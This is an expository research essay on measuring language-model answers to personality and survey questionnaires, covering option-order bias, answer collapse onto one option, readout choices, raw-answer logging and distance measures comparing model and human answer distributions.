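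| OPT-30B | Moderately Inaccurate, 93% (D) | Moderately Accurate, 100% (D) | Moderately Accurate, 96% (A) |

OPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B kept choosing option (A) regardless of which answer it stood for. When Song and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options but kept the statements the same, GPT-NeoX-20B's neuroticism score fell from 3.60 to 2.38.

OPT-30B's answers are harder to explain. In the reversed order, the appendix shows that it answered "Moderately Accurate" every time, and its ten figures match that constant answer to two decimals. It chose the fourth option in both the original and reversed orders, which suggests a fixed preference for (D). But in the third order, where "Moderately Inaccurate" was again fourth, it chose (A). A preference for one letter or one answer text therefore can't explain all three results. Song and colleagues tested two further orders, but the appendix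 lists them as identical to two others, apparently by mistake, so the position of each answer is uncertain.

Song and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. They first say that no model showed option-order symmetry with lettered prompts. In the next paragraph, they describe heavy concentration on one option as a feature of symmetric responses and give GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-30B as examples. Both models changed their answers when the order was reversed, so neither was symmetric. Their description of symmetric responses does fit the results from prompts without letters.

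### Removing the letters

When the options had no letters, four of the five models chose "Very Accurate" for every item, whether that option came first or last. The fifth, GPT-NeoX-20B, chose "Very Inaccurate" for 99.8% of the items with the options in their original order and for all of them with the order reversed.

All five models now had complete or nearly complete option-order symmetry, but only because they gave the same answer to every statement. Song and colleagues call symmetry a necessary condition for a reliable test, but these results show that it isn't sufficient, because a respondent can pass perfectly without ever reading the statements.

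GPT-NeoX-20B rated nearly every statement about itself "Very Accurate" with one combination of prompt and readout, and "Very Inaccurate" with the other. The two prompts that Song and colleagues selected for it had the same wording and differed only in the option letters and in whether the options began with capitals. The readout, the rule that turns probabilities into a recorded answer, also changed from comparing option letters to comparing option texts.

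### The blank statement and the recalibration

Song and colleagues tested whether the statements mattered by running the same prompts with the statement left blank, which they call content-free prompts. Because these prompts contain no statement to judge, any preference for an option must come from the rest of the prompt or from the model itself. For each of the five models, the option it preferred on the blank prompt was also its most common answer to the real items, both with and without letters.

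Song and colleagues' test recorded only the option each model chose, so it cannot establish their conclusion that the models could not take the meaning of the statements into account. Suppose a model gives "Very Accurate" a probability of 0.60 and "Very Inaccurate" 0.20 when the statement is blank, but 0.57 and 0.24 with a real statement. The statement has had an effect, but the recorded answer is still "Very Accurate".

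They next divided each option's probability by its probability on the blank prompt, which removes the default preference and leaves the effect of the statement. They then recorded the option with the highest result. In the example, 0.57 / 0.60 is 0.95 and 0.24 / 0.20 is 1.20, so the recorded answer becomes "Very Inaccurate".

They applied the correction to the prompts without letters, and most models' answers became more varied. GPT-NeoX-20B, which had chosen "Very Inaccurate" almost every time, now chose "Very Accurate" for 40% of the items, "Moderately Inaccurate" for 31% and "Moderately Accurate" for 22%. OPT-30B chose "Very Inaccurate" for 56% and the neutral option for 33%. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the correction mostly replaced one dominant option with another. The model had chosen "Very Accurate" every time and now chose "Very Inaccurate" for 92% of the items.

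The recalibrated answers no longer had option-order symmetry. OPT-13B chose "Moderately Accurate" for 70% of the items in the original order but only 23% in the reversed order, where it chose the neutral option for 58%. Its five trait means moved by no more than 0.16, so someone checking for symmetry with means alone could have concluded that the order hardly mattered.

Some of the recalibrated scores show that the statements had an effect. On conscientiousness, a respondent who ignores the statements must score between about 2.90 and 3.10 on this version of the inventory, apart from a chance error of around 0.1. After recalibration, OPT-30B scored 3.44, GPT2-XL 3.42 and GPT-NeoX-20B 3.41, which is too high for answers unrelated to the scoring key. But in the reversed order the same models scored 3.15, 3.07 and 3.16, so the effect was weak and depended on the layout. The default preference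 was much stronger than the effect of the statements.

### What the experiment could not show about GPT-3.5

Song and colleagues argue that their findings invalidate the practice of identifying a machine personality by matching its scores to human ones. They show that a match is poor evidence of personality. However, they didn't test GPT-3.5 or Alpaca, which both had instruction training, so their findings don't establish that those models repeated one option. A small model that only continues text may fail at multiple-choice questions for reasons that have little to do with personality.

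Their objection to sampled answers applied to the 2022 version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues. The later version addresses this objection by using greedy decoding, and its main claim is now based on Alpaca and GPT-3.5.

The later version doesn't test option order, though, and the sensitivity analysis in its appendix rewords only the prompts that give a model a personality, not the questionnaire. As evidence that GPT-3.5 understood the items, Jiang and colleagues asked it to explain its answers, and they print five examples. The explanations are coherent, but all five answers agree with the statement, including "You tend to be lazy" and "You dislike yourself". A model that habitually agrees could produce the same explanations, since it only has to find some reason for agreeing. Five examples are too few to tell whether GPT-3.5 habitually agreed.

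Both teams also gave GPT-NeoX-20B the long inventory. Jiang and colleagues reported five means between 2.98 and 3.05, with standard deviations from 1.34 to 1.41, which is close to what random choice among the five options would give. In Song and colleagues' results, almost all the answers were "Very Accurate" or "Very Inaccurate". The items and the model were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, how the teams recorded answers, or both.

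### The follow-up with chat models

Two members of Song's team soon tested models trained for conversation. In *Investigating the Applicability of Self-Assessment Tests for Personality Measurement*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave Johnson's 120-item questionnaire to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and to the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They published a revised account as *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2024). An expanded version of the experiment uses 300 items, 60 for each trait.

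The researchers took their prompts from three earlier studies. The first was Jiang and colleagues' prompt, which had lettered options. The second numbered the options from 1, "Very much like me", to 5, "Not like me at all". The third was simply a request for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The researchers also ran each prompt with the options or the scale reversed. They kept the temperature at 0.01 so that the models would nearly always give their most probable answer.

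The scores depended heavily on the prompt. On the 300 items, ChatGPT's openness was 4.48 with the first prompt, 3.32 with the second and 2.57 with the third. Gupta and colleagues compared the scores with Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether values in one set tend to be higher than those in another. Of the 30 tests for each model, the difference was statistically significant in 29 for ChatGPT, 19 for the largest Llama model, 26 for the middle one and 24 for the smallest.

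Half of those tests were meant to measure the effect of option order, but as Gupta and colleagues describe them, they compare the three reversed prompts with one another, which tests the effect of wording again. Measuring the effect of order requires comparing each prompt with its own reversal. A separate grid of results for ChatGPT includes these comparisons, and nearly all the differences in the grid are significant.

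The chat models also show signs of single-option collapse. With the lettered prompt reversed, Llama-2-13B scored exactly 4.00 on all five traits of the 120-item questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.00 on each. These figures are much more likely to be raw answers, with the model giving the same answer 120 times, than reverse-scored ones. If Gupta and colleagues had reverse-scored the answers, the model would have had to agree moderately with every positively keyed item and disagree moderately with every negatively keyed one, and so describe itself as equally conscientious, agreeable and neurotic. Reverse-scoring 120 identical answers of 4 would have given standard deviations between 0.87 and 1.00, which look human. ChatGPT came close to the same pattern on the 300 items, with means from 3.93 to 4.05 and standard deviations of 0.40 or less.

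ChatGPT's results with the third prompt are ambiguous in another way. When Gupta and colleagues reversed the meaning of the numbers, its means went from between 2.47 and 2.68 to between 3.22 and 3.60. For each trait, the two means are about equally far from 3, on opposite sides. If the researchers converted both versions to a common scale, ChatGPT typed about the same numbers both times, regardless of what they meant. If they kept the numbers as typed, ChatGPT's answers expressed mild agreement with the statements both times, and the apparent effect of order comes from the scoring. The means fit both explanations, so deciding between them would require the numbers ChatGPT actually typed.

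## Recording answers so that distributions can be compared

If researchers save every answer exactly as the model gave it, before any scoring, they can avoid doubts like the one about which numbers ChatGPT typed. Anyone can later compute scores from these raw answers, which can't be recovered from a mean.

### Whom the answers stand for

Before collecting answers, the researcher has to decide whether the model represents one respondent or a population, because this determines what to compare it with. One respondent's distribution of answers across items should be compared with those of individual people, whereas a population's distribution on each item should be compared with the shares of people who chose each option.

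Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 items about the habits of language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, for a total of 258,097 responses. Contreras treated each model as one respondent, so to find groups of items that vary together, he used 15 runs per model and gave each run a weight of 1/15.

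In *Probable but Not Valid*, the models represent a population. Each model answered 68 items about work on behalf of 100 real Lithuanian employees, whose profiles listed eleven facts such as age, position and sector, so each employee counts as one respondent.

### One line for every answer

A log with one line per answer could have these fields:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
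| Respondent and run | profile 17, run 3 | Keeps repeated runs apart from different people |
| Item and its position | "Love to help others", 41st | Earlier items can influence later answers |
| Options as shown | (A) Very Inaccurate … (E) Very Accurate | Gives the meaning of a letter or number |
| Full output | "I'd say D." | Allows a second attempt at interpreting it |
| Option recorded | Moderately Accurate | Gives the raw answer distribution |
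| Option probabilities, if available | 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.55, 0.13 | Allows other readouts later |
| Status | valid, refused, "Don't know" or unreadable | Shows what is missing |
| Settings | model version, prompt, temperature | Allows someone to repeat the run |

The option order matters because researchers often combine orders to cancel out a preference for one position. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) describes asking every item twice, once with the options running from high to low and once from low to high, and averaging the two answers. On a five-point scale, a model that always picks the first option would score 5 and then 1, averaging 3 on every item. A model that picked the neutral option both times would also average 3, so only the separate answers distinguish the two models.

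A note saying that a scale was "reversed" is not enough, because an answer of "1" could then mean opposite things. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) is inconsistent about which kind of reversal it used. Its description reassigns the numbers, so that 1 changes from "Very important" to "Not important". Its printed example keeps each number attached to its text, so that 1 still means "Very important" but comes last.

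### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes refuse to answer, choose "Don't know" or write something that matches no option. If the researcher drops these cases without counting them, the remaining answers may not represent the whole questionnaire.

Rupprecht and colleagues asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Overall, 96% of the answers were usable. On questions about elections, however, Qwen2.5-7B gave no answer on the scale in 91.3% of cases, so a distribution based on the other 8.7% would describe its behaviour poorly. The 91.3% combines "Don't know" with invalid answers. A model that declines to give an opinion and one that can't follow the format need different remedies, so the log should record the two kinds of answer separately.

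The prompt affects how many answers are lost. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts for the same questionnaire. When the instructions were written as they would be for a person, rule-based checks found no recognisable option in 1.99% of answers. Asking for answers in JSON reduced this to 1.17% and eliminated refusals, which were already rare.

Saving the full output also protects against errors in interpreting it. When Rupprecht and colleagues used language models to extract the chosen option from longer replies, accuracy ranged from 77% to 97.5%. A hand-written text pattern extracted the correct option from every reply in their validation sample.

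### Keeping the key in its own column

The log should keep raw answers, the scoring key and scored answers in separate columns, so that reversed answers are not compared with unreversed ones. *Probable but Not Valid* corrects an earlier audit that made this mistake. On "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 1.86 and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini averaged 1.97, but the audit reversed only the human answers, which raised the human mean to 4.14 and made the two appear to disagree sharply.

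Reversing the model answers as well raised every model's overall similarity to people, which the audit scores from 0 to 1 by combining five measures. The median gain was 0.093, but some models gained much more than others. The change moved gpt-5.4-mini from first place among 37 models to tenth among 36, and MiniMax M3 took first place.

The audit recommends checking one item with a known answer, such as the one about resisting new ideas. This is a good way to find coding errors, but a model can fail the check even when the coding is right. Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86 on that item before reversal because it answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Its answers to negatively keyed items are closer to the human ones when they are wrongly left unreversed, so the key has to come from the questionnaire's documentation rather than from whichever coding gives the better match.

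A blank field also caused an error in the earlier audit. The script selected rows partly by reasoning setting, which was blank for the statistical baselines, and the software did not treat two missing values as equal. The script therefore found no rows for the baselines and counted one of their five measures as zero, so the best baseline scored 0.688 instead of 0.927. Writing "not applicable" in the field would have prevented this.

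### How the readout changes the distribution

In September and October 2026, several companies released what they call decision models, which return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text. *Probable but Not Valid* tests fourteen of them. One item was "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time". For one employee, the model Jev 1.13 gave "never" a probability of 0.01, "rarely" 0.15, "sometimes" 0.53, "often" 0.30 and "always" 0.01.

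Suppose the model returned these same probabilities for 100 employees. The recorded distribution would depend on the readout:

| Readout | Recorded answers |
|---|---|
| Most probable option (greedy) | 100 "sometimes" |
| Expected score, rounded | 3.15 becomes 3, so 100 "sometimes" |
| One random draw per employee | About 1, 15, 53, 30 and 1 |
| Average of the probabilities | Exactly 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1% |

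The first two readouts record every answer as the same option, although the model put 47% of the probability on other options. Rounding the expected score can even record an option that has no probability. If a model gives "never" and "always" 50% each, the expected score is 3, which stands for "sometimes".

The audit's results show the same effect. The audit measures distance from the human answers with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Averaged over employees, the fourteen models' probabilities diverged from the human distributions by 0.037 to 0.156. The answers rounded from those same probabilities diverged by 0.218 to 0.411.

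Random draws also restore most of the spread, with divergences of about 0.04 to 0.17. But they weaken the correlations between items. The audit correlates the pattern of item correlations in each simulated sample with the human pattern, so 1 would be a perfect match. Here are four of the models:

| Model | Distance, averaged probabilities | Distance, rounded answers | Correlation match, rounded | Correlation match, random draws | Share of variance between employees |
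|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | 0.038 | 0.312 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Liquid d1 | 0.037 | 0.251 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.078 | 0.231 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.085 | 0.218 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

### Why random draws weaken the correlations

An employee's dislike of change affects their answer to every item about change, which is one reason people's answers to these items correlate. Decision models return a separate set of probabilities for each item. If the researcher draws each answer independently, only the profile connects the answers, so the same simulated employee can welcome change on one item and oppose it on the next.

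The last column of the table shows how weak that connection is. It gives the share of the variance in a model's answers that comes from differences between employees' expected scores. The rest comes from the spread of the probabilities within each employee. Call this share b, and suppose it is the same for two items. Independent draws add variance to each item but no covariance between them, so

correlation of drawn answers = b × correlation of expected scores

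For Clef, b is 0.05. Even if its expected scores on two items were perfectly correlated, the drawn answers would correlate at only 0.05. Among the 263 employees in the human data, the average correlation between items is 0.22. With 100 simulated employees, two unrelated items typically correlate at about 0.1 in either direction by chance, which is enough to largely hide Clef's correlations between items. Mercury Decide has the largest b of the fourteen models, so drawing answers weakens its correlations the least.

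Rounding avoids the random noise, but it removes the spread. The audit therefore advises researchers to choose the readout before they see any scores. Jev's overall score is 0.681 with rounding and 0.786 with the most probable option. Switching from the first to the second would move it from 27th place to fifth among the 47 text-generating models in the audit. Most of the gain comes from the least stable of the five measures.

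A researcher who saves the full probabilities can compute all of these readouts later. A log of rounded answers allows only one.

### When the probabilities are already concentrated

Repeated sampling can't produce spread that a model's probabilities don't contain. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as people with given demographic traits. They ran each of 100 person-question combinations 50 times at temperature 1.0, and in 57% of them the model gave the same answer every time.

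Raising the temperature would help little. In a simpler test, Jang and colleagues told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. In some such tests, the two leading options were more than 14 apart on the logarithmic scale that models use internally, which makes one over a million times as probable as the other. This gap is divided by the temperature, so reducing it from 14 to 0.85, which corresponds to 70/30 odds, would take a temperature of about 17. The provider allows at most 2.

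When a provider hides the probabilities, repeated sampling is a reasonable substitute. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, Contreras found a correlation of 0.999 between the mean of 30 runs and the expected score. But the shares of individual options are less certain than the means. With 30 runs, the typical error for an option with a true probability of 50% is 9 percentage points, and an option with a probability of 3% has a 40% chance of never appearing.

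### First-token probabilities and written answers

With ordinary chat models, researchers usually get option probabilities from the first token of the reply, for example by comparing the probabilities of "A" through "E". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) notes that this can fail when the model starts with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or when it uses "A" as the first word of a sentence rather than as an option label. The paper suggests writing the beginning of the reply for the model, so that the option label comes next.

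Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which the most probable first token often did not match the answer the model wrote. They compared eight methods of obtaining answers, using ten models, four political surveys and 32 million simulated answers. They asked each question with four versions of the option list, with or without labels and in either order. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the versions in the largest models was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write one of the valid options in a fixed format. Starting the reply with "My answer is" raised the first-token figure only to 0.32.

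First-token probabilities were also much further than written answers from the human distributions on two German election surveys, where the options were parties. On the only survey with rating scales, the two methods did about equally well, but that survey contributed only seven questions and 500 people, too few to settle which method is better for Likert questionnaires. Ahnert and colleagues advise against token probabilities in general. A cautious researcher can save both the probabilities and the written answer and report how often they don't match.

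It also helps to save the probability that falls outside the answer options. If the five labels have a total probability of 0.30, rescaling them to add up to 1 hides the 0.70 probability that the model begins its reply with something else.

### Asking the model for the distribution

Another way to get a distribution is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. Jang and colleagues did this with one call per question and no simulated people. On 100 five-point opinion questions, the stated distributions had an average total variation distance (which also runs from 0 to 1) of 0.22 from the real survey results, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated people. On the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, they were still closer to the survey results than the simulated answers were, at 0.34 against 0.49.

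Ahnert and colleagues instead asked for a separate distribution for each simulated person and averaged them. This came closer to the human results than single written answers on three of their four surveys, but did slightly worse on the fourth, the rating-scale survey. The two studies used different models and distance measures, but the simplest explanation may be that describing a whole population is easier than describing one person's possible answers.

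A stated distribution is an estimate of how people answer. It contains no individual respondents, so it can't provide correlations between items. It also doesn't show which options the model picks when it takes the questionnaire itself.

### Presentation settings

A researcher can present each item in a new conversation, ask the items in turn in one conversation, or put the whole questionnaire in one prompt. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, compared these methods on 10.8 million answers. Ten models simulated 7,530 Americans, who had rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. With Llama-3.3-70B, the simulated ratings within demographic groups were on average 14.7 points from the human distributions with separate items, 14.2 with a running conversation and 13.6 with a single prompt. The single prompt was also the fastest, at about an hour and a half, compared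 with nearly three and a half hours for separate items and nine and a half for the running conversation. Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model, did best with separate items.

These differences are modest, and a 101-point scale is not a Likert item. The choice may matter more for correlations. In *Probable but Not Valid*, the text-generating models answered all 68 items in one reply, so each answer could depend on the earlier ones. Most of them matched the human pattern of correlations better than any decision model did, but their correlations were too strong, with a median of 0.36 compared with 0.25 for the same 100 employees. The two kinds of model differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

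When a model answers several items in the same conversation, their order can affect its answers. *CAPE* (2025) compares random order, grouping by trait and rotating through the traits. The personality profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

The order of the options can have a much larger effect. In Rupprecht and colleagues' experiment, all nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was more than twentyfold. Several of the older models that Song and colleagues tested favoured the first option instead, so researchers can't correct for this bias by assuming its direction.

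Some researchers use a model's sensitivity to the prompt to spread out its answers. Jang and colleagues varied the option order, the question wording and the placement of the person's description from call to call, which reduced the distance from the human results from 0.46 to 0.36. Varying only spaces, punctuation and the opening words barely increased the spread. However, a model that always picks the first option will look evenly spread once the order is random. In a check on two other models, the pooled answers were closer to the distribution the model stated when asked than to an even spread (0.29 versus 0.36 for one of them), so the added spread was probably not just a position effect. Saving the option order for every call lets other researchers test this.

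Answer labels and task instructions also affect the distribution. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small models a Big Five questionnaire with five equivalent versions of each part of the prompt. The labels, for example, were 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, or x1 to x5. Distributions from two equivalent prompts differed on average by about half a scale point to one point. In most models, changing the labels or the task instruction shifted the answers more than rewording the item did. They read these distributions from token probabilities, so written answers might be less sensitive to such changes.

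Temperature usually has a smaller effect than option order. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the distance from the human results by only 0.015. The log should record the temperature the provider actually used. *Probable but Not Valid* requested 0.7 for its newer text-generating models, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 models ran at the provider's default.

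## Measuring the distance between model and human answers

A researcher who has saved the raw answers can calculate two kinds of measures. Concentration measures show how strongly one set of answers favours a few options, while distance measures show how much two sets, such as a model's and people's, differ.

OPT-30B is a good test case because its standard deviations resembled people's even though 93% of its answers were "Moderately Inaccurate". The table gives the shares that Song and colleagues report for the model and for people. Two of the distance measures use the running totals, which add the shares from left to right.

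| | Very Accurate | Moderately Accurate | Neither | Moderately Inaccurate | Very Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 6.88% | 0% | 0% | 93.12% | 0% |
| People | 14.80% | 29.08% | 18.98% | 21.77% | 15.37% |
| OPT-30B, running total | 6.88% | 6.88% | 6.88% | 100% | 100% |
| People, running total | 14.80% | 43.88% | 62.86% | 84.63% | 100% |
| Gap between running totals | 7.92 | 37.00 | 55.98 | 15.37 | 0 |

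The people probably answered a shorter questionnaire than OPT-30B, which answered 989 items. After reverse scoring, the people's answers average 3.40, close to the 3.38 average of the five human trait means from the 120-item questionnaire. Different items could explain a small gap between the two rows, but not one this large.

### Concentration

The modal share, which is the share of answers on the most common option, is 93% for OPT-30B and 29% for people. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how the other answers are spread. Someone who splits their answers evenly between two options has a modal share of 50%, and so does someone who gives half their answers to one option and spreads the rest evenly over the other four.

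Entropy takes all the options into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers on option i, and an unused option adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 bits if every answer is the same and 2.32 bits if all five options are equally common. Bits are hard to picture, so it helps to convert entropy into an effective number of options, 2^H, which is the number of equally common options that would give the same entropy. The two respondents with a modal share of 50% have 2 and 4 effective options.

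For people, H is 2.28 bits, or 4.8 effective options out of a possible 5. For OPT-30B, it is 0.36 bits, or 1.3 effective options.

Concentration measures don't show which options a respondent prefers. A model that always answers "Very Accurate" and a person who always answers "Very Inaccurate" get identical values on all three.

### Four distances

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result:

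TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The sum is halved because an answer missing from one option always appears under another, and so is counted twice. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes total variation as the smallest fraction of answers that would have to change option for the two distributions to match. OPT-30B chose only one option more often than people did, by 93.12 − 21.77 = 71.35 percentage points, so its distance from people is 0.71.

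Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2. In terms of entropy,

JS = H(m) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)]

For OPT-30B and people this is 1.82 − ½ (0.36 + 2.28) = 0.50 bits. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the model and the human data, then shows you one answer drawn from the chosen source. The divergence is the average amount of information you gain from that answer about which source it came from. It ranges from 0, when you learn nothing about the source, to 1 bit, when you can identify the source with certainty.

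Some studies, including *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), report the related Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions directly. It is infinite in one direction when one distribution has no answers for an option that appears in the other. This would happen with OPT-30B, which never chose three of the five options. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, which includes every option that appears in either one.

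Published Jensen-Shannon figures are not always comparable. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would turn a divergence of 0.50 into 0.71. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 would turn the same divergence into 0.35.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the options are. On a Likert scale it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

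W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

F(k) and G(k) are the running totals up to option k. The gaps in the table add up to 1.16, so answers would have to move an average of 1.16 steps along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here it is 0.56, at the neutral option. Neutral or "Accurate"-side answers made up 63% of people's answers and 7% of OPT-30B's. Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, report this statistic and Wasserstein distance when comparing models' trait scores with those of people from six countries.

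### Which measures respect the order of the options

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence do not depend on the order of the answer options. Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic do, but only Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the answers are. Suppose every human respondent answers "Moderately Accurate". A model that always answers "Very Accurate" is one step away, and a model that always answers "Very Inaccurate" is three steps away. Wasserstein distance gives these models scores of 1 and 3, while the other three measures give both the maximum score of 1.

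Wasserstein distance, though, assumes that all steps on the scale are equal. Moving from "Moderately Accurate" to "Neither" counts the same as moving from "Moderately Accurate" to "Very Accurate", although the first changes agreement into neutrality and the second only strengthens the agreement.

It also tends to favour answers in the middle of the scale, because the middle option is at most two steps from any other. The next table shows the distance from the human shares for OPT-30B and two imaginary respondents, one who always picks the neutral option and one who picks at random.

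| Respondent | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Wasserstein (steps) | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| Always neutral | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| Random choice | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic rank the neutral respondent as more human than OPT-30B, while the other two measures rank it as less human. A researcher who reports only Wasserstein distance could therefore improve a model's result by making it more noncommittal.

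It makes sense to report one measure of each kind. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances and averages them into one composite. The two separate distances are more informative, since an average would hide a disagreement like the one in the table.

Rescaling can also make a poor match look reasonably good. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* divides Wasserstein distance by its maximum so that questions with different numbers of options are comparable, and *Reward Model Perspectives* converts distances to an alignment score where 1 is a perfect match. The maximum on a five-point scale is 4, so OPT-30B would have a normalised distance of 0.29 and an alignment of 0.71, even though it gave 93% of the statements the same answer.

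### The same answers after reverse scoring

These are the results for the same model and people before and after reverse scoring:

| Measure | Raw answers | Scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share, OPT-30B and people | 93% and 29% | 52% and 32% |
| Effective options, OPT-30B and people | 1.3 and 4.8 | 2.6 and 4.7 |
| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Jensen-Shannon (bits) | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Wasserstein (steps) | 1.16 | 0.61 |
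| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Reverse scoring splits the single peak in OPT-30B's distribution into two, with 52% of the scores at 2 and 41% at 4. The human distribution was already spread out and changes much less. As a result, the total variation distance between the two falls by 40% and the Wasserstein distance by nearly half, although the underlying answers are the same.

This happens only when the researcher combines items before measuring the distance. On any single item, reverse scoring flips both the model and human distributions, so all four distances stay the same.

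Trait scores lose even more information, because each one averages scored answers. So comparing distributions of trait scores, as Dey and colleagues do, can't replace comparing the answers themselves.

### Pooled and per-item comparisons

A pooled comparison combines all the answers from a questionnaire and measures one distance, while a per-item comparison measures the distance on each item and averages those distances. The two methods can give very different results.

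Suppose 90% of people answer "Moderately Accurate" to "Love to help others" and 10% answer "Moderately Inaccurate", and that the percentages are the other way round for "Yell at people". A model that reverses the percentages on both items has the same pooled distribution as people, half on each option, so its pooled distance is 0. On each item, though, its total variation distance is 0.8 and its Wasserstein distance is 1.6. Pooling can hide such differences but can't add any, because the pooled distance is at most the average per-item distance when all items have equal weight.

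Pooling the raw answers doesn't change the total variation or Wasserstein distance for a constant responder, because the model gives the same answer on every item. But pooling makes a respondent who picks at random look much closer to people. The random respondent in the earlier table is only 0.11 from people, because people also use all five options about equally often over a whole questionnaire. On items where most people agree, the distance would be much larger.

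In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people and seven language models how a companion robot should behave in 210 situations at home. If the user is upset but busy working, for example, the robot might offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. Total variation is a suitable measure here, unlike Wasserstein distance, because the 18 possible behaviours have no natural order.

Averaged over all situations, the models' choices were close to people's, with total variation distances from 0.086 for GPT-5.6-sol to 0.172 for Qwen3.8-Max. Within a single situation, however, people chose 4.68 different behaviours on average, while the models chose between 2.06 and 3.46. Entropy was 1.72 bits for people and 0.62 to 1.32 bits for the models, equivalent to about 3.3 equally likely choices for people and 1.5 to 2.5 for the models.

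The number of different choices depends on how many answers there are, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare choice. Each situation had between 11 and 28 usable human answers and up to 16 from each model. Xu and colleagues therefore cut every group down to the size of the smallest one for that situation. Instead of drawing one random subset, they calculated the average over all possible subsets:

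expected number of different choices = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)]

N is the number of people, Nᵢ is the number who chose behaviour i, m is the size of the subset, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. If only one of 28 people chose a behaviour, it has a 50% chance of appearing in a subset of 14. The correction lowered the human average only from 4.96 to 4.68, so sample size explains little of the gap.

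The comparisons differ in more than whether they are pooled or separate. Xu and colleagues sorted the 18 behaviours into seven categories before calculating total variation, and merging categories can't increase it but can reduce it. The models' answers also came from 16 personality descriptions, which Xu and colleagues don't regard as a random sample of human personalities. Other descriptions might have produced more varied answers.

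*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) measures Jensen-Shannon divergence on each of 68 survey items before averaging. Item characteristics account for 61% of the variation in divergence, so a single average would hide large differences between kinds of item. This appears to be the audit that mistakenly reversed only the human answers to 13 items, and some of the variation may come from that error.

### Comparing one model with individual people

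The human row pools many people, so its 29% modal share is an unfair comparison for a model that represents one respondent. If five people each picked the same option every time, but a different option from one another, their pooled answers would be evenly distributed.

A fairer reference is the range of individual modal shares. The researcher calculates the modal share for every person who answered the questionnaire and reports where the model's share falls in that range. This is possible for the IPIP-NEO-120 because a public archive contains item-by-item answers.

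Research on careless responding gives an idea of how often people give the same answer to most items. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, 782 students in Spain repeatedly rated 12 current feelings on a seven-point scale, completing 33,626 forms. They gave the same rating to at least 60% of the items in 4.4% of the forms, to at least 80% in 1.5%, and to all 12 in 0.77%.

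Some of those repeated answers were probably careless. On forms where at least 80% of the answers were the same, ratings of "nervous" and "relaxed" correlated at 0.82, although the two feelings are near opposites. But the researchers excluded only forms whose answers were all the same, because someone could honestly rate most feelings near the middle of the scale.

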